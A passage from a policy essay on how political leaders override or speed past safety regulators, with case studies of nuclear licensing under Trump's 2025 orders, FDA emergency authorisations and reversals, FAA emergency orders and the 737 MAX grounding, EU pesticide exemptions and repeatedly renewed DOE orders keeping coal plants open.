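
The count is weaker evidence than it looks. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, as demand growth slowed and construction costs rose, and the NRC cannot license plants that nobody applies to build. A stronger argument is that an unbuilt reactor may leave a coal plant running, and the coal plant's pollution also harms people.

The order requires the NRC to make a final decision within 18 months on any new reactor, and within a year on whether an existing one may keep operating. If a review takes longer, a cap on fees prevents the NRC from charging for all the extra hours, so each further question may cost the agency money. The NRC can still refuse. In this respect the order is milder than Senator Cruz's AI sandbox bill, which treats a missed deadline as no objection.

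Other instructions concerned how the NRC judges safety. The agency assumes the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small. Trump called this model flawed and told the NRC to reconsider it, although in 2021 the agency had rejected petitions to abandon it. The order also told the NRC to cut staff, though it allowed some functions, including new reactor licensing, to grow. The NRC had to work on the new rules with the White House budget office and the president's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE).

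### Reactors without an NRC licence

A second order of May 2025 set up another route. The Atomic Energy Act exempts reactors from licensing if companies run them under contract with the Department of Energy and on its account, so the department can authorise them itself. Trump asked for three to reach criticality by July 4, 2026, meaning that each would sustain a chain reaction. The department chose 11 projects in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026). Four reactors met the deadline, and a fifth, built by the company Oklo, reached criticality by early August.

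The Department of Energy (2026) presented this as proof that regulatory reform can speed up innovation. The fourth company, Aalo Atomics, went from breaking ground to a chain reaction in only eight months. But Aalo ran its test at zero power, so the reactor produced almost no heat. Such a test can confirm that the fuel and controls behave as engineers calculated. It provides little evidence about whether the cooling would work at full power or after years of use.

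The department also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting the technology and working towards the president's date while judging whether the reactors were safe. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its internal safety and security rules for the programme and shared them with the companies without publishing them. The Convention on Nuclear Safety applies only to civil nuclear power plants, so it does not forbid this arrangement for test reactors, but it would apply to a commercial plant that later relied on the department's approval.

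### The dismissal of Commissioner Hanson

On June 13, 2025, three weeks after the orders, the White House told Commissioner Christopher Hanson by email that the president had dismissed him. Trump had first appointed Hanson, a Democrat, in 2020. Hanson had chaired the NRC under President Biden, and his term ran until 2029. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

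A White House spokeswoman answered that organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals, and that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority. This is an argument about democratic control, since voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body that supports nuclear power, replied that arbitrary removals create uncertainty and could delay new reactors. The statute has protected commissioners less since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. Critics said the ruling could be used against the NRC, according to Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026).

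### The position in late 2026

The NRC has carried out much of Executive Order 14300, though behind schedule. The main proposal, 553 pages long according to Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), came out more than four months after the order's deadline for proposals. Newsroom America covered the later steps through agency announcements in *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) and *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), and through a summary of the new hearing rule.

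| Instruction in the order | What the NRC did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Propose a full revision of the rules by February 2026 and finish it by November | Proposed the main rewrite in July and finalised its first major reactor rule under the order in October |
| Stop re-examining risks that the Energy or Defense Department has already addressed | Let applicants cite those departments' results, but still required them to meet NRC rules |
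| Limit the advisory committee's licensing reviews to "truly novel or noteworthy" issues | Announced a rule in November that narrows its reviews |
| Streamline public hearings | Set up three tracks in October, to resolve most cases in about a year and the simplest in about six months |

The October rule on reactors that other departments have authorised leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a larger role than the order set out. E&E News reported in July 2025 that a DOGE representative had told the agency's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" such designs. Under *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, applicants must explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and address any change in the design, site, hazards or safety assumptions, and reviewers can still ask about any gaps they find.

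The advisory committee, whose independent experts review reactor safety under a mandate from Congress, will review fewer cases. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the change, and experts do have more useful work than reviewing another copy of a familiar design. The risk is that someone must decide in advance which designs are familiar. At Davis-Besse, the danger came from corrosion in a plant of a well-known type that had been running for more than twenty years.

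When Trump signed the orders, Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, warned that the nuclear industry itself would fail if safety was not a priority. As of December 2026, there is too little operating experience to judge that prediction, because the test reactors are few and new and the main rewrite of the rules is too recent to have affected many plants.

The dismissal is more worrying than the deadlines. If the NRC approves a reactor too quickly, neighbours can use its published review to challenge the approval in court. But a commissioner who votes for a doubtful licence for fear of being dismissed leaves as little to review as the minister's new appointees did in the triage example.

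## Medicines, 2004 to 2026: emergency authorisation and political reversal

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medicines may go on sale in the United States, has less legal protection from politicians than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president can dismiss the FDA commissioner without giving a reason. The agency is part of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the law gives its powers over drugs to the health secretary, who delegates them to the commissioner.

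### How emergency use authorisation works

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must normally provide "substantial evidence" from controlled trials that the drug works, and those trials can take years. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress wanted a way to release treatments sooner after a biological or chemical attack. In 2003 it created emergency use authorisation for military emergencies, and in July 2004 it extended the power to civilian ones.

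Emergency authorisation of medicines is the most developed permissive override in American law. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* (2020), the health secretary must first declare that circumstances justify emergency authorisations. The declaration needs a basis, such as a finding by the defence secretary of a military emergency, or by the health secretary of a public health emergency affecting national security. A "significant potential" for an emergency is enough.

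To authorise a product, the FDA must then conclude that it "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. FDA guidance, quoted in Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021), describes "may be effective" as a lower level of evidence than ordinary approval requires.

A drug can pass this test even if it probably does not work. Suppose a disease kills 20 of every 100 hospital patients. A new drug has a one-in-four chance of cutting the deaths to 12, and a three-in-four chance of having no effect on the disease and killing one more patient through side effects. On average, the drug would prevent 2 deaths per 100 patients and cause 0.75, so using it is better than waiting. But it is still probably killing more patients than it saves. The case for authorising it depends on somebody finding out quickly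 whether it works and stopping its use if it does not.

For an unapproved product, the FDA must, as far as practicable, set conditions to ensure that doctors and patients learn what remains unknown about it, that patients are told they may refuse it, and that someone monitors side effects. The FDA can also restrict who distributes or receives the product. The government must publish each authorisation with reasons, and the FDA's web page *Emergency Use Authorization* adds the authorisation letters, fact sheets and scientific reviews.

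The limits on duration are weaker. The secretary's declaration originally lapsed after a year unless the secretary renewed it, but Congress removed that expiry date in 2013. An authorisation now lasts until the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation, which it may do once the product no longer meets the criteria. FDA's *What happens to EUAs when a public health emergency ends?* explains that an authorisation can outlast the public health emergency, which is declared separately. The FDA must review authorisations periodically, and after a year the manufacturer must receive a written explanation of what is preventing ordinary approval. The statute commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which usually prevents courts from reviewing them.

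The first emergency authorisation helped the government get around a court order. In October 2004 a federal judge stopped the armed forces from forcing troops to take an anthrax vaccine, because the FDA had not properly approved it against inhaled anthrax. In January 2005 the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use, which allowed vaccination to resume on the condition that troops could refuse.

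### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

On March 19, 2020, President Trump said that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria and lupus drug, "could be a game changer" against COVID-19. On March 28 the government office that develops emergency medicines asked the FDA to authorise hydroxychloroquine and a related drug, chloroquine, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. The FDA agreed the same day. Rick Bright, who ran the office, later said in a whistleblower complaint that his superiors had pressed for much wider use and that he had accepted the hospital limit as a compromise.

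The evidence was thin. As FDA (2020) recounted when it ended the authorisation, the evidence consisted mainly of laboratory tests, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients whose virus levels fell faster than those of a non-randomised comparison group. Doctors knew the drugs' side effects well from treating other diseases. Together, this could just about support "may be effective", but it would have fallen far short of the standard for ordinary approval.

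Better evidence came from RECOVERY, a British trial sponsored by Oxford University. It randomly assigned 1,542 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,132 to usual care. Within 28 days, 25.7 percent of patients assigned the drug had died, compared with 23.5 percent of those given usual care. The hazard ratio was 1.11 (95 percent confidence interval 0.98 to 1.26), so the results were compatible with anything from a 2 percent lower death rate to a 26 percent higher one. They ruled out a meaningful benefit but did not prove that the drug increased deaths.

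The FDA's pharmacologists also found that papers the agency had relied on in March had wrongly estimated how much of the drug would be free to act on the virus in the lungs. The authorised dose would provide too little, and a dose high enough to work would be too toxic. The FDA revoked the authorisation on June 15, eleven weeks after granting it. A slower review might have caught the error before the agency authorised the drug.

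Doctors learned almost nothing from the authorisation. By late May the national stockpile had sent out about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine, and the government had outcome reports for 1,762 patients who took it. That was more patients than took the drug in the British trial, but the American reports had no comparison group, so nobody could tell whether the 31.7 percent who died would have survived without it.

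It is also impossible to say how many people the authorisation harmed. By May 6 the FDA had collected reports of 109 patients with serious heart problems after taking either drug for COVID-19, 25 of whom died. Only five of all the reports it had collected, on these and other side effects, mentioned use under the authorisation. American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a different disease without asking the FDA, and many did. Prescriptions for hydroxychloroquine rose by nearly 2,000 percent in March, although the authorisation was in force for only the last four days of the month.

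Some White House officials did not accept the revocation. The Democratic-led House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis reported in 2022 that a volunteer adviser working for Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had drafted a request to restore the authorisation and arranged for a Detroit hospital group to submit it. The FDA refused the request in August 2020.

The FDA was less steady over convalescent plasma, a treatment made from the blood of recovered patients. It authorised plasma on August 23, the day before the Republican convention, after Trump accused the agency of stalling. Commissioner Stephen Hahn badly overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and later apologised.

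### The vaccine standard of autumn 2020

The FDA did better with vaccines, because it announced what evidence it would want before any company had applied. In September 2020 it drafted guidance asking companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for at least two months after the last dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within about six weeks. Under this standard, the FDA could not have authorised any vaccine before the presidential election on November 3.

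The guidance needed White House approval, and Mark Meadows, the chief of staff, objected to its two-month standard. Trump called it "a political move". While the draft was stuck, the FDA's vaccine chief, Peter Marks, circulated the same standard in an appendix to briefing papers for the agency's outside advisers. The FDA published the papers on October 6 without asking for approval, and Meadows called Hahn later that day to say the formal guidance could go ahead.

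Publishing the standard made it harder for the FDA to back down, because anyone could now see if it later accepted less data, and that would have damaged public trust in the agency. The White House had also lost its main reason to hold up the formal document, since the companies already knew what it said. It is uncertain how much difference publication made. Pfizer did not announce its first results until November 9, so the FDA might not have authorised a vaccine before the election anyway.

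The FDA came under pressure again in December. According to press reports, which the subcommittee found consistent with Hahn's own account, Meadows told Hahn on December 11 to resign if the FDA did not authorise Pfizer's vaccine that day. The FDA did authorise it, but Hahn had told Meadows the evening before that the agency had decided to go ahead. The threat therefore came too late to change the decision, though it may have sped up the paperwork.

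### British and European versions

Britain had authorised the same vaccine on December 2 under Regulation 174 of the Human Medicines Regulations 2012. The regulation, little more than a sentence long, lets the government temporarily allow the supply of an unlicensed medicine in response to the spread of a disease, toxin, chemical agent or radiation. Legally the decision is the health minister's, but in practice the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) examined the evidence and decided.

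EU countries could also have used an emergency exception, somewhat like the one the EU later wrote into its AI Act for systems whose assessment is unfinished. Instead, they waited for a conditional marketing authorisation, which licenses a medicine that addresses an unmet need on the condition that the company completes its studies.

| | US emergency use authorisation | EU conditional authorisation | UK temporary authorisation |
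|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA, under powers delegated by the health secretary | European Commission, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency | MHRA, on behalf of the health minister |
| Evidence | Product "may be effective" and benefits outweigh risks | Benefits outweigh risks, and the company is likely to supply full data | No standard in the regulation |
| Duration | Until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it | One year, renewable | "Temporary", with no fixed period |
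| Pfizer's vaccine | December 11, 2020 | December 21, 2020 | December 2, 2020 |

The EU's yearly renewal gives a company a reason to finish its trials, because it could otherwise lose its licence. But the legal differences mattered little for Pfizer's vaccine. All three regulators examined the same trial of about 44,000 people and reached the same answer, so we cannot tell from this case whether a looser legal test leads to worse decisions. The later regulators did learn from Britain's earlier rollout. Two health workers there had severe allergic reactions on the first day of vaccinations, and the FDA's advisers knew this when they met two days later. But waiting was also risky, because COVID-19 was killing more than two thousand Americans a day.

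### Plan B, 2011 to 2013

Trump's officials pressured the FDA in 2020 but did not formally overrule it on hydroxychloroquine or the vaccine. President Obama's health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, had formally overruled the agency in December 2011, apparently the first time a cabinet member publicly reversed an FDA decision.

The case concerned Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive pill that works best within 24 hours of sex. Girls under 17 needed a prescription, and older buyers had to show a pharmacist proof of age. The manufacturer, Teva, applied to remove these restrictions. FDA scientists found that adolescents could use the pill safely without a doctor, and Commissioner Margaret Hamburg agreed. On December 7 Sebelius ordered her to refuse the application, and Hamburg published a statement saying she disagreed.

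Sebelius argued that Teva's studies did not cover every age at which a girl could buy the pill. She noted that about one girl in ten reaches puberty by 11, and that the youngest girls differ from older adolescents in how they think and behave. Obama supported her, saying that a 10- or 11-year-old should not be able to buy such a drug "alongside bubble gum or batteries".

Teva did not appeal. The dispute reached court because women's health advocates had filed their own petition for access to emergency contraception, and the FDA rejected it five days after Sebelius's order. On April 5, 2013, federal judge Edward Korman ruled in *Tummino v. Hamburg* that both refusals were "arbitrary, capricious, and unreasonable". American agencies may change their policies, but they must acknowledge and explain the change. Korman found that Sebelius had forced the FDA to depart from its usual practice without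 doing either.

The missing data were the plainest example. The FDA had told Teva that its studies did not need a minimum number of 11- to 13-year-olds, so Sebelius had rejected the application for lacking data that the agency did not require. The FDA also routinely used results from one age group to judge a drug for another. A review of 166 products for children found that the agency had relied at least partly on such results to judge whether the drug worked for 82.5 percent of them.

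Korman was also unpersuaded by the argument about how young girls think. An FDA official had answered this argument years earlier, saying that immaturity affects a girl's decision to have sex, but the legal question was whether she could follow the label. Korman added that 12 percent of Americans over 16 have trouble reading documents such as prescription labels, yet the FDA still lets them buy medicines. He also noted that Sebelius had not named any harm the pill would do to an 11-year-old or given any reason for refusing it to girls of 13 to 16.

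He considered her motive "obviously political", since an election was approaching, but found her reasons inadequate whatever her motive. He did not decide whether a health secretary may ever overrule the FDA, saying only that it was "hardly clear" she had the power. In her defence, many parents would regard a child's access to contraception as a moral question for an elected government. But the legal test was only whether buyers could use the drug safely, and Sebelius had presented her objection as one about data.

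In 2009 Korman had found political interference in an earlier Plan B decision and sent the question of younger girls' access back to the FDA, which took almost three years to answer. This time he ordered the agency to lift the restrictions within 30 days. The government appealed, and he accused it of a "filibuster" (Gaffney, *Judge Demolishes FDA's Plan B Appeal, Claims Agency Actions Undermining Public Confidence*, 2013). On June 10 the government announced that it would drop the appeal (JURIST, *Increased Access to Emergency Contraception in Tummino is Good Policy*, 2013), and the FDA approved unrestricted sales of Plan B One-Step later that month.

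Hamburg's statement helped the judge because he could compare the experts' conclusion with the reversal. But the restrictions had lasted another eighteen months, and the ruling came too late for anyone who had needed the pill in that time, since it works for only a few days after sex. Nobody knows how many pregnancies resulted. A study cited in the ruling gives some idea of the obstacles. Researchers posing as 17-year-olds telephoned 943 pharmacies, and in 19 percent of the calls staff wrongly told them they were too young to get the drug at all.

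### Agency leaders who overrule their reviewers

A senior FDA official can also overrule the agency's scientists. This is usually lawful because the official has the authority to sign the decision. Outsiders may never hear of the disagreement.

In June 2024 Peter Marks overruled his reviewers to widen the approval of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The main trial had missed its goal, but Marks thought that other measurements in the trial, taken together, showed a benefit. The wider approval included boys who could no longer walk. In 2025 two such boys died of liver failure after treatment, and the FDA later withdrew the approval for patients like them. The permissive decision had exposed patients to a fatal risk, though the reviewers had not necessarily foreseen it. Their main objection was that nobody had proved the treatment worked.

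Vinay Prasad, who succeeded Marks in 2025, instead overruled staff to restrict access, limiting new COVID-19 vaccines from Novavax and Moderna that May to older people and those at higher risk, although reviewers had supported wider use. He reasoned that COVID-19 had become less dangerous, so even rare side effects might outweigh the benefits for healthy younger people.

On February 3, 2026, Prasad signed a letter refusing to review Moderna's new flu vaccine. A trial of 40,000 people had found it more effective than a standard flu shot in adults aged 50 and over, according to PBS News' *Moderna says FDA will now consider its new mRNA flu shot* (2026). Prasad objected to the comparison with a standard shot because American guidelines prefer a stronger one for people over 65. People familiar with the decision told the news site STAT that he had overruled career scientists. The health department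 disputed this and said staff had reached a "diverse set of conclusions", as CIDRAP's *FDA reverses course, refuses to review Moderna’s application* reported. The vaccine scientist Paul Offit, a critic of the decision, wrote in *Weaponizing the FDA Against Vaccines* that the head of the vaccine office had written a detailed memo arguing for a review.

Prasad's objection was reasonable for people over 65 but hardly applied to those aged 50 to 64. After protests from companies and scientists, the FDA reversed its decision about two weeks later and treated the two groups separately. Moderna would seek full approval for the younger group and accelerated approval for the older one, with a further study to follow, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Reverses Course, Will Review Moderna's Flu mRNA Vaccine Application After All* (2026).

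Agreeing to review Moderna's flu vaccine did not commit the FDA's staff to approving it. In June, before a meeting of outside advisers, the staff pointed out weaknesses in the company's data, according to *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine* (Alvarado, 2026). *Amenable FDA review bodes well for Moderna's mRNA flu shot* (Kansteiner, 2026) interpreted the same documents as favourable to the company. If the refusal had stood, the advisers would not have had this evidence to discuss.

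In June 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. also dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on vaccines, and appointed new ones. He said the dismissed members had conflicts of interest and that public trust required a "clean sweep". In December 2025 the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. If that vote leads to more infections, much of the harm will take decades to appear, because hepatitis B damages the liver slowly.

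At the end of November 2026, Kennedy named an ally, Sara Brenner, as acting head of the FDA, according to PBS News' *RFK Jr. names ally and MAHA supporter Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Trump had withdrawn his nominee for the permanent post two weeks earlier, when support among Senate Republicans seemed to be slipping. Hahn, looking back on 2020, told the House subcommittee that the government should seriously consider making the FDA independent of the health department. Independence would have stopped Sebelius, but it might not have been enough under President George W. Bush. Korman found in his 2009 ruling that Bush's White House had influenced the Plan B decision through the FDA commissioner's own office.

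## Aircraft, pesticides and power plants: review deadlines and renewed exemptions

Judge Korman ruled on Plan B sixteen months after Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA. American aviation law gives reviewers far less time. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stops a pilot or an airline by emergency order, a separate board has five days to decide whether there was an emergency and 60 days to decide the case. European pesticide law and American electricity law rely mainly on limiting exemptions to 120 and 90 days respectively, but officials have repeatedly renewed many of them.

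### Emergency orders against pilots and airlines

The FAA issues the certificates that pilots, mechanics, airlines and aircraft designs need, and it can suspend or revoke them. The holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an agency outside the FAA. An appeal normally puts the FAA's order on hold, so a pilot can keep flying until the board decides. But under 49 USC 44709(e), the order takes effect immediately if the FAA tells the board that an emergency exists and that safety requires immediate action.

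The holder then has 48 hours to ask the safety board to review the emergency finding, and the board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the order goes on hold like any other. Either way, the board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days of its filing. Congress added the five-day review in 2000, after pilots complained that the FAA was treating ordinary cases as emergencies.

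A 2009 case shows why the law treats whether a pilot flew unsafely and whether revocation can wait for an appeal as separate questions. Two Northwest Airlines pilots lost track of where they were and flew about 150 miles past their destination, Minneapolis. Six days later the FAA revoked their licences by emergency order. Hardly anyone doubted that they had flown unsafely, but the airline had already suspended them, so it is less clear why the revocation could not wait. They appealed and settled the following year.

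Under the aviation deadline, David Geisen would have had a ruling on his ban from the nuclear industry within about two months of his appeal, instead of waiting until 2009. The reviewer would also have come from outside the agency that issued the order.

Five days is too short to test much evidence. The judge who reviews the emergency finding has traditionally assumed that the FAA's allegations are true and asked only whether they would justify acting at once. The judge can therefore reject an emergency finding whose allegations would not justify acting at once, but an order based on false allegations will usually stay in effect until the full hearing.

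### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA can ground an entire aircraft type under a broader emergency power in section 46105(c). An airline or manufacturer that objects must go to a federal appeals court, which has no five-day deadline. But in March 2019, critics accused the FAA of using this power too late.

On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond and let other 737 MAXs keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

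The second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in Ethiopia on Sunday, March 10, 2019, killed 157 people. China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft on Monday, while the FAA said it was too early to draw conclusions. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union followed on Tuesday. That day, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told President Trump that the aircraft was safe. In the evening, the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review had found "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

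Canada grounded the 737 MAX on Wednesday morning, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. That afternoon Trump announced that the United States would do the same, and the FAA issued the order.

It is unclear whether Trump overrode anyone. Elwell said the FAA made the decision itself after receiving better satellite data and physical evidence from the crash site. But the president announced it less than a day after the agency had publicly refused, so outsiders could not easily tell whether the FAA changed its position because of the evidence or because of the White House.

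The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that individual FAA engineers had reached the same conclusion earlier and recommended a grounding soon after the second crash. One preliminary calculation put the risk of another accident far above the FAA's own limit, but managers wanted more detailed data first. That standard would be sensible for deciding what caused a crash, but it was too demanding for deciding whether to stop flying, because a third crash could have killed another 150 people, while a mistaken grounding would have forced airlines to cancel some flights.

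The 737 MAX case supports letting someone outside a regulator stop a product when the regulator is slow, but it supports giving that power to a president more weakly. No MAX crashed during the three days of hesitation. The fatal delay came in the months after the Lion Air crash, when no president or minister intervened and no other country grounded the aircraft. Muilenburg's conversation with Trump could also have led to an intervention in Boeing's favour. Other countries' regulators were a better check, because each could ground the aircraft in its own airspace and the FAA then had to explain publicly why it disagreed.

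Trump also left the FAA to decide when the aircraft could return to service. The agency took twenty months, and its new head, Steve Dickson, flew the modified aircraft himself before approving it. A restrictive override of this kind does limited damage to oversight even if mistaken, because the regulator still judges whether the product is safe before it goes back into use.

### Europe's 120-day pesticide authorisations

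In the European Union, the European Commission must normally approve a pesticide's active chemical, and each country must authorise the products that contain it. Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets a country skip the ordinary requirements for up to 120 days if a danger to crops "cannot be contained by any other reasonable means". The country must tell the Commission and the other members at once, but it does not need their consent. The Commission can later forbid the country from repeating the exemption.

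In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees. Farmers had mostly used them as a seed coating, and sugar-beet growers used them against aphids that carry a virus. Many governments responded to the ban with emergency authorisations. Pesticide Action Network Europe, a campaign group, counted 236 emergency authorisations of banned pesticides between 2019 and 2022, nearly half for neonicotinoids.

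A 120-day limit does little to restrict a pesticide used as a seed coating. Farmers sow sugar beet once a year, so one authorisation covers the whole sowing season, and the government does not need another until the next spring. The chemical can stay in the soil for more than a year, so the limit controls how long companies may sell the treated seed but has little effect on how long bees and other insects are exposed.

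Some of the emergencies were real. In 2020 the virus cut France's sugar-beet harvest by roughly 30 percent, and the French parliament amended its own ban to allow exemptions until 2023. The European Food Safety Authority examined 17 authorisations for sugar beet that eleven countries had granted in 2020 and 2021, and found all of them justified. In early 2020 the Commission forbade Romania and Lithuania to repeat certain other neonicotinoid authorisations. But a pest that returns every spring is a permanent problem, and repeated emergency exemptions give seed companies and growers less reason to find another solution.

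The EU's Court of Justice ended most of this in January 2023, in case C-162/21. Belgium had authorised neonicotinoid seed treatments in 2018 for sugar beet and several vegetables, and Pesticide Action Network Europe and a beekeeper had challenged the decision. The court held that article 53 lets governments depart from the ordinary conditions for authorising a product, but does not let them authorise seed treatments that the Commission has expressly banned. The judges relied on the regulation's purpose of protecting health and the environment, and on its preference for pest control without chemicals.

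Within days of the ruling, the French government dropped its plan to authorise treated sugar-beet seed for a third year. The ruling stopped the renewals, which the time limit had failed to do, because it removed the power to grant the exemption at all. However, it came more than four years after the Belgian authorisations, and it does not cover pesticides that lack approval but are not expressly banned.

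After leaving the EU, Britain kept its own version of article 53 and added a better test. It authorised a neonicotinoid for sugar beet every year from 2021 to 2024, but farmers could use it only if a scientific forecast of virus infection passed a set level. In 2021 the forecast was just below the required 9 percent of the crop, so nobody used the treated seed. In 2022 the forecast was nearly 70 percent, and farmers sowed it. The test was not a complete safeguard, because ministers granted the 2022 authorisation against the advice of their own expert committee, which thought the likely harm to bees outweighed the benefits. The government refused the application for 2025.

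The United States has a similar exemption under section 18 of the federal pesticide law, which lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allow a state to use an unregistered pesticide in an emergency, usually for up to a year. In 2019 the EPA let eleven states use sulfoxaflor, an insecticide toxic to bees, on cotton or sorghum. Ten of them had received the same exemption for at least four years in a row, according to the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group. Under EPA rules, three years of exemptions without an application for ordinary registration count against granting another.

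### Power plants kept open 90 days at a time

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order a power plant to run during a war, or when "an emergency exists" because of a shortage of electricity, a sudden rise in demand or similar causes. Nobody has to request the order. Since 2015, an order that may conflict with environmental law has been limited to 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the relevant environmental agency and finding that renewal is necessary to meet the emergency and serves the public interest.

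The power works well for a storm. In late January 2026, grid operators and utilities from Texas to New England asked to run plants beyond their pollution limits during severe cold. According to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026), New York's order lasted one week, and most of the others ended within about ten days, even with extensions. The operators had no reason to ask for more time once the weather improved.

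Since May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright has also used section 202(c) to stop old plants from closing. The first was J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan that was due to shut on May 31, 2025. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned the closure for years. The state's utility regulator and the regional grid operator had approved it after finding that new sources would more than replace the lost power and be cheaper and cleaner. Eight days before the plant was due to close, Wright ordered it to stay available. His order was a permissive override of two oversight bodies that had already examined whether the region would have enough electricity.

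Six more plants followed. *Power Magazine*, an industry publication, noted in *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) that the grid operators had not asked for the orders and had approved the closures without identifying risks specific to them. The table combines the department's lists for 2025 and 2026.

| Plant | First order | Orders so far | Current order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
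| Campbell, Michigan | May 23, 2025 | 7 | February 12, 2027 |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania | May 30, 2025 | 7 | February 18, 2027 |
| Centralia, Washington | December 16, 2025 | 4 | December 11, 2026 |
| Schahfer, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
| Culley, Indiana | December 23, 2025 | 4 | December 18, 2026 |
| Craig, Colorado | December 30, 2025 | 4 | December 25, 2026 |
| Stanton, Florida | June 4, 2026 | 3 | February 28, 2027 |

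Eddystone burns oil and gas, and the others burn coal. The seven plants' orders have reached an expiry date 26 times in total, and Wright has renewed them every time.

Electricity customers pay most of the cost. Wannier, Baskin and colleagues (2026) used company filings to estimate the cost at each plant in *Unpacking the Cost of 202(c) Orders*. They work for the Sierra Club, an environmental group that is suing over the orders. Campbell cost $290 million to run under the orders in 2025 and earned $155 million from selling power, for a net cost of $135 million, or about $605,000 a day. Federal regulators have let Campbell's owner recover its costs from customers in eleven states. Centralia's owner asked for nearly $20 million for the first 90 days, although the plant sat idle for months, according to Canary Media, a clean energy news site.

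The total cost of the orders is disputed. In May 2026 a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost of the Campbell orders at $43 million, Canary Media reported. By November the company said it had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open, according to Walton (2026) in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*. Estimates can differ widely depending on whether they subtract the plant's earnings and whether they include the part of the original investment that the owner had not yet recovered. The Sierra Club puts the cost for all the plants together at more than $600 million, Daly (2026) reported in *Defying court order, Energy Department again forces Michigan coal plant to stay*.

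The benefits are harder to measure. Wright says the orders have prevented blackouts and probably saved lives, while environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell was ever needed to avoid an outage. John Moura of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, said in February that the orders had helped overall. He added, "Some are helpful, some maybe not," according to the trade publication Utility Dive. His assessment is a fair reason to keep the power, but it does not justify renewing every order.

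### Why the expiry date did not end the orders

How much an expiry date achieves depends on how likely renewal is. If an official renews a 90-day order with probability p each time it runs out, and each decision is independent of the last, the order lasts on average

90 / (1 − p) days.

With an even chance of renewal each time, a 90-day order lasts 180 days on average. If the official renews it nine times out of ten, the average is 900 days, or nearly two and a half years. If renewal is certain, the order never ends. Halving the period to 45 days would halve both averages, but an order that is certain to be renewed would still never end.

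An official who has to answer the same question again is almost certain to renew the order. In his first Campbell order, Wright found "a shortage of electric energy" and of generating plants in the Midwest. Old plants close and demand grows over years, so if this counts as an emergency in May, it will still count in August. When Wright issued the seventh order in November 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) said that the conditions behind the original order "persist". Utility Dive reported that the department had used almost the same sentence when it renewed the two Indiana orders in March. The yearly renewal of national emergencies has the same weakness.

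The department does sometimes cite new facts. Its August 2025 renewal for Eddystone cited the grid operator's use of the plant during heat waves in June and July, according to S&P Global. The seventh Campbell order cited a federal assessment of the previous winter. But a grid operator may run a plant just because it is available and cheaper than the alternative at that hour. To show that the emergency continued, the department would need evidence that the region would have run short of power without the plant. If each renewal had required such evidence, some of the orders might have lapsed.

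Renewals can also help create the shortage that justifies them. Grid operators hold auctions to pay companies for having plants ready, and high prices encourage investors to build more. Benjamin Chagnon, a lawyer for the environmental groups, told the court that keeping Campbell open indefinitely could distort these auctions and crowd out other investment, according to Utility Dive. If investors hold back because they expect Campbell to stay open, the region will have fewer new plants when the next order expires, and the secretary will have a stronger case for renewing it. This is the commitment problem again, but here the plant's competitors are responding to the expected exemption.

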